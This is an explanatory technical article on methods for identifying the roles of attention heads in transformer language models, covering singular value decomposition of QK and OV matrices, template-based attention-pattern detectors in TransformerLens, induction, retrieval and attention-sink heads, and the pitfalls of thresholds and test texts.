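# Singular value decomposition and attention-pattern classification as tools for identifying the roles of attention heads

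## What an attention head computes, and what singular value decomposition does to it

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and a model contains hundreds or thousands of them. Training sets their weights and nobody assigns them roles, so researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have to work out afterwards what each head does. They do this in two main ways. The first is to run the model on some text and score or classify the heads by their attention patterns, the tables that show which tokens a head draws on. The second is to analyze the head's weight matrices without using any text, mostly by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra technique that splits a matrix into simple pieces and ranks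 them by strength.

Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

### One head, step by step

The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Each layer reads from it and adds something back, first through the attention heads and then through a small feed-forward network (the MLP). The heads in a layer work in parallel and each adds its own contribution, so it makes sense to ask what a single head does. This is harder to see in textbook descriptions, which stack the results of all the heads and multiply the stack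 by one large output matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that you can cut this matrix into blocks, multiply each head's result by its own block, and add up the products to get the same output.

Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector of token $i$, a column of 768 numbers. The head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, are $64 \times 768$ and map a residual-stream vector to a vector of 64 numbers, where 64 is the head dimension. The fourth, $W_O$, is $768 \times 64$ and maps a vector of 64 numbers to one of 768.

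The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ for the token receiving information and a key $W_K x_j$ for each token that might supply it. The attention score of the pair is the dot product of query and key divided by 8, the square root of the head dimension. In a model like GPT-2, a mask rules out tokens that come later in the text. The softmax function then exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by their total, giving positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights fill one row of the attention pattern $A$, and saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token's weight in that row is large. The head also computes a value $W_V x_j$ for each token, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O$ to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream of token $i$.

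Written out, the queries, keys and values drop out of sight:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{8}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j .$$

The four matrices appear only in two products. The QK matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes from the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source tokens is completely separable from the choice of what to move from them. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

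Both products are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, with 589,824 entries each. Their rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix's output, is at most 64 because the head works with vectors of 64 numbers. For the OV matrix, this means that at least 704 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream have no effect on what the head writes. Models never compute these products when they run, because that would waste a great deal of computation. Researchers compute them afterwards, or work with the factors, to study the head.

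### Why researchers decompose the products and not the separate matrices

Singular value decomposition is applied to the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ rather than to the four stored matrices, because the 64 numbers inside the head have no fixed meaning. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_K$ by $M W_K$ and $W_Q$ by $M^{-\top} W_Q$ can change both stored matrices drastically. The QK matrix stays the same, since $W_Q^\top M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$, and so does every attention score. $W_V$ and $W_O$ can likewise be changed using a second matrix and its inverse without affecting their product.

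A toy head shows the damage. Let the residual stream have 3 dimensions and the head 2, with

$$W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 0 & 0\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A change of basis inside the head gives different factors with the same product:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

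The old $W_V$ has singular values 1 and 1, and the new one has about 1.62 and 0.62. Decomposing $W_V$ alone would show a dominant direction in the second head and none in the first, even though both heads compute the same function.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the QK and OV matrices as the canonical representation of a head. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) criticize studies that explain a model's behavior by measuring angles between key vectors or singular values of matrices internal to the head. They point out that two sets of weights that compute the same function can give different angles. They accept that such geometry is a fact about the particular weights that training produced, but argue that any more general claim requires showing that the geometry recurs across training runs.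 The directions that SVD finds in the QK and OV matrices avoid this problem because they are directions in the residual stream, which a change of basis inside a head leaves unchanged.

Many newer models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that attention scores depend on the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens. Each head then has a family of QK matrices, $W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$, one for each distance. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026), the only changes to the query and key matrices that preserve the whole family are a rotation and a rescaling within each of the two-dimensional planes in which the rotary mechanism acts. The separate matrices are therefore less ambiguous than without rotary embedding, but still not unique. A researcher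 who wants a single QK matrix for such a head has to pick a distance, and $\Delta = 0$ gives the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the OV matrix doesn't have this problem, because the freedom on the OV side does not depend on how the model encodes position.

### The decomposition

Singular value decomposition writes any real matrix of rank $r$ as a sum of $r$ terms,

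$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top .$$

The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_r$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of $u_1, \dots, u_r$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive and in descending order. Each term $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ is a matrix of rank one, called a singular component. Applied to an input $x$, it takes the dot product of $v_k$ and $x$, which measures how much of $v_k$ is in $x$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$, and outputs $u_k$ scaled by the result.

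For the toy OV matrix above the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The strong component, with singular value 3, has input direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and output direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$. The weak one, with singular value 1, has input direction $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and output direction $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$. The rank is 2, so there is no third component, and the third coordinate of the input has no effect. The input $x = (1,0,0)$ contains equal amounts of both input directions. The components map it to $(1.5,\,0,\,1.5)$ and $(0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$, which add up to $(2,0,1)$, the first column of the matrix. Keeping only the strong component gives $(1.5,\,0,\,1.5)$, which is a fair approximation,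 and no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original in the sum of squared errors over all entries. But the component that best approximates the matrix isn't necessarily the most important to the model, because a singular value measures how strongly the head would amplify its input direction, not how often the residual stream contains that direction.

In an OV matrix $v_k$ is the read direction of the component and $u_k$ its write direction: what the component picks up from the attended token, and what it adds at the receiving one. In a QK matrix nothing is written, and both vectors serve as inputs. If $a_k$ is the query direction and $b_k$ the key direction, the score is

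$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(a_k\cdot x_i)(b_k\cdot x_j),$$

so each component contributes when the receiving token has something of $a_k$ and the candidate token something of $b_k$. Papers often speak of left and right singular vectors instead, and the usage shifts with the notation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, for instance, use a software library that multiplies matrices from the other side, and what they call a right singular vector of the OV matrix is a write direction. They also extend the naming of heads to components, so that 3.0.0 is the first component of head 3.0. In GPT-2 small a head has 64 components in its QK matrix and 64 in its OV matrix. Because the pieces add up to the whole, a researcher can set one singular value to zero, split the edited product back into two factors, and run the model without that component.

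### Signs and near-ties

The decomposition does not determine two things that affect how to interpret a singular vector. The smaller one is the sign of the vectors in each component. Since $(-u)(-v)^\top = uv^\top$, flipping both vectors together gives an equally valid decomposition, and software returns one or the other arbitrarily. Neither end of a read direction is therefore the "positive" one, and an interpretation has to cover both. Only the pairing of the ends is meaningful. If one end of the read direction leads to one end of the write direction, the opposite end leads to the opposite end. In a QK matrix, a component raises the score when both tokens lie on the positive side and also when both lie on the negative side.

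Ties between singular values do more harm. Suppose the toy matrix had singular values 1 and 1 in place of 3 and 1. It would then be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and one could describe it with the read directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, or with $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, or with any other perpendicular pair in the same plane, provided the write directions turn along with them. The plane is a fact about the matrix and the individual vectors are a choice.

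Trained weights hardly ever have exactly tied singular values, but near-ties also cause problems, because a small disturbance is enough to mix the singular vectors. If the two non-zero entries are 1.01 and 0.99, putting 0.01 into the two empty places beside them, in the first and third rows, rotates the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. With entries of 3 and 1, the same disturbance rotates them by about 0.3 degrees. Wedin's theorem puts a general limit on this effect. In the version in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), the error in the space spanned by the top $r$ singular vectors is at most $\sqrt2\,\|E\| / (\sigma_r - \sigma_{r+1} - \|E\|)$, where $\|E\|$ is the size of the disturbance and must be smaller than the gap $\sigma_r - \sigma_{r+1}$. A single component from the middle of the list needs a clear gap on both sides, according to *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular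 Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016). So before labelling the twentieth component of a head, for example, one should check how close its singular value is to the nineteenth and twenty-first. If they are close, a little more training could well produce a different twentieth component, and one should label only the space that the whole cluster spans.

### What the two matrices leave out

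The formulas so far have fed $x_i$ straight into the head, but in a real transformer it first goes through layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues show that one can fold the subtraction, which is linear, into the neighbouring weight matrices together with the learned weights and constants. The division can't be folded in because the standard deviation varies from token to token. Leaving the constants aside, the true score is the one computed from the folded QK matrix, divided by the standard deviations of both tokens. Dividing by the receiving token's standard deviation rescales a whole row of scores, which sharpens or flattens the attention but keeps its order. Dividing by each candidate token's standard deviation can change the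 order. For example, products of 12 and 10 become 4 and 5 if the candidates' standard deviations are 3 and 2. Folding also changes the matrix and therefore its singular values, so results from folded and unfolded weights are not comparable.

$W_Q^\top W_K$ also leaves out the bias vectors that GPT-2 adds to each query and key. The query's bias, multiplied with the keys, favours some tokens whatever the receiving token is. Conversely, a component with a large singular value will have no visible effect on attention if every token contains about the same amount of its key direction. This is because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the scores in a row, as Bento notes in discussing his own measure. Another layer normalisation, just before the unembedding matrix that turns the residual stream into a score (logit) for each possible next token, interferes in the same way with attempts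 to read a head's output as a list of favoured tokens.

### A known circuit as a testing ground

Testing whether a tool finds the right role for a head requires heads whose roles are already known. These usually come from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) analysed in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and over 100,000 such sentences it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. By replacing the outputs of individual heads and measuring the effect, Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes, three of which explain most of it. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and record that the name has occurred before and where. Inhibition heads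 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John", and pass this record on in a form that changes the queries of the name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). Name mover heads attend to names and copy them into the prediction, and because the inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John", they copy "Mary". The account is incomplete, since other heads took over when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, and performance fell by only 5%. But it is detailed enough that later work on GPT-2 small still uses it, including *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

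A description of a head's role has to state both where the head attends and what it writes, because neither determines the other. In the same circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names just as the name movers do, but they write in the opposite direction and make the attended name less likely. Wang and colleagues call these heads negative name movers, and attention patterns alone would not distinguish them from name movers. Heads that attend to different tokens can also supply the same signal. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads (which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token) attend to the token after it, yet both have the same function in this task.

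## Detecting head types by matching attention patterns to templates

The most common way to find heads of a given type is to compare each head's attention pattern with a template, a matrix of the same size that marks where the researcher expects an ideal head of that type to attend. The researcher runs the model on chosen text, saves every head's attention pattern, and scores each one by how well it matches the template. Heads that score above a threshold get the label. This takes little compute, because one run of the model yields the patterns of all its heads.

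### Three templates and two formulas

TransformerLens, an open-source library for looking inside language models, has a detector with built-in templates for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. The account here follows the source code as printed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026). Let $t_i$ be the token at position $i$, and let $D_{ij}$ be the template's entry in row $i$ (the attending token) and column $j$ (the attended token). All entries are 0 except these:

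$$D^{\text{prev}}_{ij}=1 \ \text{ if } j=i-1,$$
$$D^{\text{dup}}_{ij}=1 \ \text{ if } j<i \text{ and } t_j=t_i,$$
$$D^{\text{ind}}_{ij}=1 \ \text{ if } j\le i \text{ and } t_{j-1}=t_i .$$

The previous-token template is a diagonal line of ones that depends only on the length of the text, while the duplicate-token and induction templates also depend on which tokens it contains. The code makes the induction template by shifting the duplicate-token template one column to the right, which moves each mark from an earlier copy of the current token to the token that followed that copy. When a token occurs twice in a row, the second copy is the token that followed the first, so its mark falls on itself. Users can also supply their own matrix.

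For a head with attention pattern $A$ on a text of $n$ tokens, the detector computes one of two scores, named "mul" and "abs" in the code:

$$\text{mul}=\frac{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}D_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}},\qquad \text{abs}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{ij}\,|A_{ij}-D_{ij}| .$$

"Mul", the default, is the share of the head's attention that falls on marked cells. "Abs" measures how far the whole pattern departs from the template. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* suggests "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work, because with "abs" a template can contain fractions. If the template puts 0.2 on one token and 0.8 on another, the "abs" score improves as the head gets closer to that split, whereas "mul" gives the same score for any split between two marked tokens.

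The choice between "mul" and "abs" hardly matters for the three built-in templates, which contain only zeros and ones. If a template marks $m$ cells, the absolute differences add up to $n+m-2\sum A_{ij}D_{ij}$. Since the rows of $A$ sum to 1, $\text{abs}=2\,\text{mul}-m/n$, so the two scores rank the heads in the same order on any one text. The documentation gives −1 as the lowest possible "abs" score, but that is only right if no row of the template has more than one mark. On a text with many repeated words, the "abs" score for duplicate-token heads can fall well below −1.

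One option excludes attention to the first token (column 0), and another excludes each token's attention to itself (the main diagonal). Under "mul", the code sets these entries of $A$ to zero, so they add nothing to either sum. Under "abs", it sets their differences to zero but still divides by the full $n$.

### A worked example

The example text is A B C A B C, preceded by a start token that the library adds by default. The weights below are invented to describe a head that attends to the start token until a token repeats, then puts half its attention on the token that followed the earlier copy. The letters P, D and I show which cells the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction templates mark.

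| Attending token | start | A₁ | B₁ | C₁ | A₂ | B₂ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.0 | | | | | | |
| A₁ | 0.9 P | 0.1 | | | | | |
| B₁ | 0.8 | 0.1 P | 0.1 | | | | |
| C₁ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 P | 0.1 | | | |
| A₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 D | 0.5 I | 0 P | 0 | | |
| B₂ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 D | 0.5 I | 0 P | 0 | |
| C₂ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 D | 0.5 I | 0 P | 0 |

The seven rows hold 7 units of attention in total. Dividing the attention in each template's cells by this total gives "mul" scores of 1.5/7 = 0.21 for induction (I), 1.1/7 = 0.16 for previous-token (P) and 0.3/7 = 0.04 for duplicate-token (D). Dropping the start token removes 4.7 units and leaves 2.3. Dropping each token's attention to itself removes another 0.3.

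| Template | "mul", nothing dropped | "mul", start dropped | "mul", start and self dropped | "abs", nothing dropped | "abs", start and self dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| previous-token | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.54 | 0.06 |
| duplicate-token | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.15 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| induction | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Attention to the start token distorts the raw scores in two ways. It adds to the denominator, so a head that does induction whenever possible scores only 0.21. (Even a perfect induction head couldn't score above 3/7, or 0.43, on this text, because only three of the seven tokens have an earlier copy.) Attention to the start token also makes the head look like a previous-token head, because the start token comes just before the first A. That single cell supplies 0.9 of the 1.1 units of attention counted in the previous-token score. With the start token dropped,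 the previous-token score falls below the duplicate-token score.

But after dropping the start token, the score no longer reflects how little attention the head puts on other tokens. A head that put 0.99 of its attention on the start token and the other 0.01 on the I cells would get a perfect 1. If a head attends only to the start token, "mul" becomes zero divided by zero. "Abs" gives that head 0.57 for both induction and duplicate-token, not far below the 0.71 of the head in the table. It seems best to report both the score without the start token and the amount of attention dropped.

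Two quirks in the code can spoil a comparison without raising an error. If the user passes a list of texts with the name of a built-in template, the function ignores the other options and scores each text using "mul" with no exclusions. Also, when exclusions are used with "mul", the function writes zeros into the stored attention pattern, so a second call on the same saved run starts with those zeros already in place.

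### The prefix-matching score

A head can get a high induction score on ordinary text by accident, because it might attend to words that would plausibly come next, and some of those will have followed an earlier copy of the current word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define induction heads by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the only clue to the next token is what followed the current one last time. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses such prompts for much the same reason, to keep the ordinary statistics of language out of the measurement.

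Each test sequence is a start token followed by a block of 25 random tokens repeated four times, with the most and least common tokens excluded. The prefix-matching score is the model's average attention from a token to particular positions in the earlier repeats, taken over ten such sequences. If the block is $N$ tokens long, the most recent earlier copy of the token at position $i$ is at $i-N$, and an induction head should attend to the token after it, at $i-N+1$.

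Papers are inconsistent about which cell this is. Olsson and colleagues write that an induction head attends to "the token which induction would suggest comes next", which is $i-N+1$. But in their recipe they refer to the tokens that *preceded* the same token in earlier repeats, which read literally means $i-N-1$. A September 2022 correction replaced a phrase that described the right cell ("preceded by the current token") with one that describes the cell on the other side of the earlier copy. Wang and colleagues use the token after the first occurrence, as does *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the name "prefix matching score" for attention to the earlier copy itself, at $i-N$. Adewuyi's GPT-2 tutorial, *Attention sink*, gives a formula for $i-N$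 and code for $i-N+1$. A duplicate-token head would score near 1 at $i-N$ and near 0 at $i-N+1$, so it is worth checking the code before comparing two papers' scores.

The averaging is ambiguous too. With four repeats, a token in the last one has three earlier copies, which gives three cells to average over, but its attention to them can't total more than 1. A plain average over all such cells therefore can't exceed 0.5. Yet *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, which repeats a block of 50 random tokens four times, reports scores of up to 0.98 in Llama-3-8B. Presumably its code sums each token's attention to its matches before averaging over tokens.

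Prefix matching is half of the definition. The other half is copying: the head's output has to raise the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues test this on a separate sequence of 25 random tokens. They multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its effect on each logit, subtract the mean, set negative values to zero, and compute how much of the remaining increase goes to the attended token as opposed to the other tokens in the sample. They rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. (By their own account they forgot the start token in this test, and some heads that do match prefixes on real text get oddly low scores without one.)

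Researchers disagree about whether the copying test can be skipped. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* argues that prefix matching is enough, because a high score indicates induction heads specifically, while less relevant heads often copy well. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores tend to have positive copying scores, and that the tendency is stronger among the highest scorers. But prefix matching alone can't rule out a head that suppresses what it attends to. Wang and colleagues noticed that the negative name movers of GPT-2 small suppress the next token on repeated random tokens. For heads 5.5 and 6.9, two of the five heads with the highest induction scores in that model, they checked copying separately by taking the dot product of the head's output with the unembedding vector of the expected token.

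In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how much of a head's behaviour a template captures. In small two-layer models without MLPs, he replaced a head's real attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the damage from removing the head this avoided. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The previous-token template is therefore close to a full description of that head's attention, but the induction template leaves out a good part even in a tiny model. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found a similar sensitivity to longer matches in the larger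 Mistral-7B, where 107 heads favour one-token matches by a factor of at least three, and for 101 of them the preference grew with the length of the match.

### Retrieval heads

A related detector looks for heads that fetch facts from a long document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, build it on the needle-in-a-haystack test. They insert a short passage (the needle), such as a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, into a long text that has nothing to do with it, and ask a question that the needle answers. While the model writes its answer, they check each head at each step. A head copies a token if two conditions hold: the token that the model is generating belongs to the needle, and the position that receives the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and contains that same token. If $k$ is the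 set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues average each head's score over about 600 tests per model, which combine three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten insertion depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. They also check that the model couldn't have answered from its own knowledge, so a correct answer has to come from the text.

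When the model is in the middle of reciting the needle, the retrieval score uses the same cell as induction, where the head attends to the token that followed the current token in the needle. But the retrieval score also covers the first word of the answer, where the current token need not have occurred in the needle. It also differs from "mul" in counting only the largest weight. A head with 0.4 of its attention on the right token gets full credit if every other token has less, and no credit if the first token of the text has 0.5. Wu and colleagues saw retrieval heads attend mostly to the first token of the text when the model made up an answer instead of finding the needle.

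An average score can also hide how a head's behavior varies between tests. Wu and colleagues separately count how often a head copies at least one token. In a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token context, 12 heads did so in every context tested. Weaker heads copied only certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park". Such a head has a low retrieval score even if it copies those phrases reliably.

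The algorithm is still in use, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) restates it with little change. The main objection to it is that it only finds verbatim copying. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, point out that a head which locates a relevant passage so that the model can paraphrase it or reason from it may score nothing. They use real tasks in which annotators have marked the relevant passages, and measure how much attention goes from the question to those passages:

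$$\text{QRscore}(h)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\ \sum_{j\in \text{relevant passages}}A^{h}_{ij},$$

where $q$ is the set of tokens in the question. The model doesn't have to generate anything, and fewer than 100 examples were enough.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only eight of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 by the retrieval score. Switching off the new 32 made the model fail almost completely on the needle test, while switching off the original 32 did much less damage. This is surprising because the original detector was built on the needle test, whereas the new heads were found using a different task, 70 questions about long chat histories. The heads that visibly copy the answer may depend on other heads that find it first, but the overlap figures alone don't establish this.

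### Attention sinks

Since attention to the first token interferes with every other score, a detector for it is useful in its own right. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the first column of the attention pattern,

$$\alpha_1=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i1},$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and positions count from 1, and say that a head has an attention sink if $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.3. A model's sink score is the percentage of its heads above that line. The first token can only attend to itself, so $\alpha_1$ is never below $1/T$, and in practice the sink score falls as texts get longer. For this reason they compare models only at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

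The head in the worked example has $\alpha_1=4.7/7=0.67$, so it counts as a sink head by this rule, although it is also an induction head. A head can be both because its attention has to go somewhere even when there is no match. Adewuyi identified GPT-2's induction heads on repeated random tokens and then ran them on 128 tokens of ordinary text, where nearly all their attention went to the first token.

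Strictly, a sink is a token from which little is copied, and $\alpha_1$ doesn't measure copying. As evidence that little is copied, Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so even a large attention weight on it adds little to the output. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) accounts for this in the detector with value-weighted attention, which reduces a weight's contribution if the value vector it multiplies is small. Unlike dropping column 0, this discounts sinks at any position and keeps the first token when a head does copy information from it.

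The main weakness of the standard $\alpha_1$ rule is that it assumes a fixed sink position. *Surgery* (2026) instead defines the sink as the token that receives the most attention across the heads, then gives each head a sink value for that token. This is usually the first token in language models, but *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, the first position was the most-attended one in under 0.1% of cases. The $\alpha_1$ rule would therefore have missed almost every sink in that model. Oskin uses a broader definition that counts as sinks the start token, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in a 2,048-token window. These tokens received 60% of all attention when Mistral-7B processed novels.

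### Where to draw the line

Every detector so far needs a cut-off, and there is little justification for the ones in use. Wu and colleagues use 0.1. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* counts the heads with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, while Adewuyi uses 0.4 for a nearly identical test. Gu and colleagues say there is "no principal way" to find the best threshold for sinks. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and not too sensitive to text length. Even so, 0.3 has become a convention for sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses it for Mamba, which has no softmax attention, so one has to reconstruct an attention matrix from the weights and activations.

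The exact threshold matters little when the scores fall into two clear groups. Olsson and colleagues report a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, and the separation is sharper in their small models than in their large ones. Depending on the model, 25% to 52% of heads have retrieval scores above zero but below 0.1, so a slightly lower threshold could include many more heads. Zhang and colleagues avoid a threshold by taking a fixed number of top-scoring heads, 16 in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in Llama-3.1-70B, but the choice of number is also arbitrary.

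Oskin's census of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B suggests that choosing a threshold is not the only difficulty in labelling heads. He assigned each head's attention, excluding sinks, to twelve operations, including attending to the previous token, to the token after the last occurrence of the current one, and to distant content words. For the median head, the best-fitting operation accounts for only 23% of that attention, so a label such as "induction head" often describes only the largest part of a mixture. Heads look much more specialised if one merges the short-range operations into a single family, so how specialised they appear depends partly on how finely the templates divide the pattern.

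### The choice of text

A head's score depends on the text as well as the template. Olsson and colleagues compute their previous-token score on text from the training data. Wang and colleagues use the same template but compute the score on random tokens, so theirs is a different measurement. In GPT-2 small, heads 4.11 and 2.2 score highest on random tokens.

Gu and colleagues measured how attention sinks depend on the input text. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads have a sink on natural text and 91% on random tokens, but none do on a text that consists of one token repeated 64 times. In Mistral-7B the figures are 97%, 75% and zero. For models with rotary position embedding, they prove that if all the tokens so far are identical, their residual-stream vectors are too, so they all share the properties that normally single out the first token, and attention spreads out. GPT-2 XL adds a different vector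 for each position, and 62% of its heads still have a sink on the repeated token. The subject of natural text made almost no difference to how many heads had a sink.

For models that handle more than text, researchers must decide which kinds of random tokens to use. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) studies SpiritLM, a model with both text and speech tokens, and computes prefix-matching scores on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. On recorded speech, heads that match speech prefixes put relatively more attention on the matching tokens when the speaker talks slowly, which a score from random text alone would not have shown.

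Testing on repeated random blocks also hides differences among the heads that pass. When a token has several earlier copies, the induction template marks the token after each one, and "mul" gives full credit however the head divides its attention among them. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, took one clear induction head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, found others with similar attention patterns, and gave the model a line of Shakespeare repeated seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another about equally to all of them. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. All of these heads fit the same template, but they would make different predictions whenever a word had been followed by different words earlier in the text.

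### Matches that are not between identical tokens

The templates for duplicate-token and induction heads compare token identities, so "dog" does not match "Hund" or " Dog". Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy literal sequences and also help with translation, by attending to the word that is about to be translated. A test on repeated random tokens detects these heads but does not show that they help with translation. The test would miss a head that matches *only* by meaning, and researchers using the visualisation tool HeadVis have found induction heads that match by meaning or by sound.

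*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* uses a template for a looser kind of match to find heads that copy whole concepts. A word like "waterfowl" may take several tokens. A head that copies the concept should attend to the last of them, where the model has combined the tokens into a word, whereas an ordinary induction head attends to the first because that is the next token to write. The test puts a multi-token word $c_1\dots c_m$ after a random sequence, repeats the sequence, and measures attention from the final token of the repeat to $c_m$. For comparison, it replaces the word with random tokens and measures attention to the first of those. The two scores distinguish heads that a single induction score would have grouped together or missed.

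The right template for abstract rules isn't obvious. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) studies patterns such as ABA and ABB, where the model must apply a rule to new words. It identifies "symbolic induction heads", which continue the pattern according to its abstract rule. Their scores are largely unrelated to retrieval scores, so a search for heads that copy would not find them.

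### Roles without a template

A template search can only find roles that someone has already described. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) proposes a new role for heads that may have been classified under an existing label. It argues that some heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M work like a Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set and occasionally gives a false positive. These heads would register whether the current token has appeared before, without completing any pattern. A head can do that by attending to earlier copies of the current token, which is what the duplicate-token template detects. If so, a template match cannot distinguish between the two descriptions, and evidence for the new role has to come from elsewhere, such as the errors a Bloom filter would make.

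Longer lists of templates classify more attention, but not all of it. In Oskin's census, the twelve operations cover 83% of the attention outside the sinks. The remaining 17% matches none of the twelve and goes to function words ("the", "of") at least 65 tokens back. Oskin interprets this attention as padding that keeps the softmax stable, much as a sink does.

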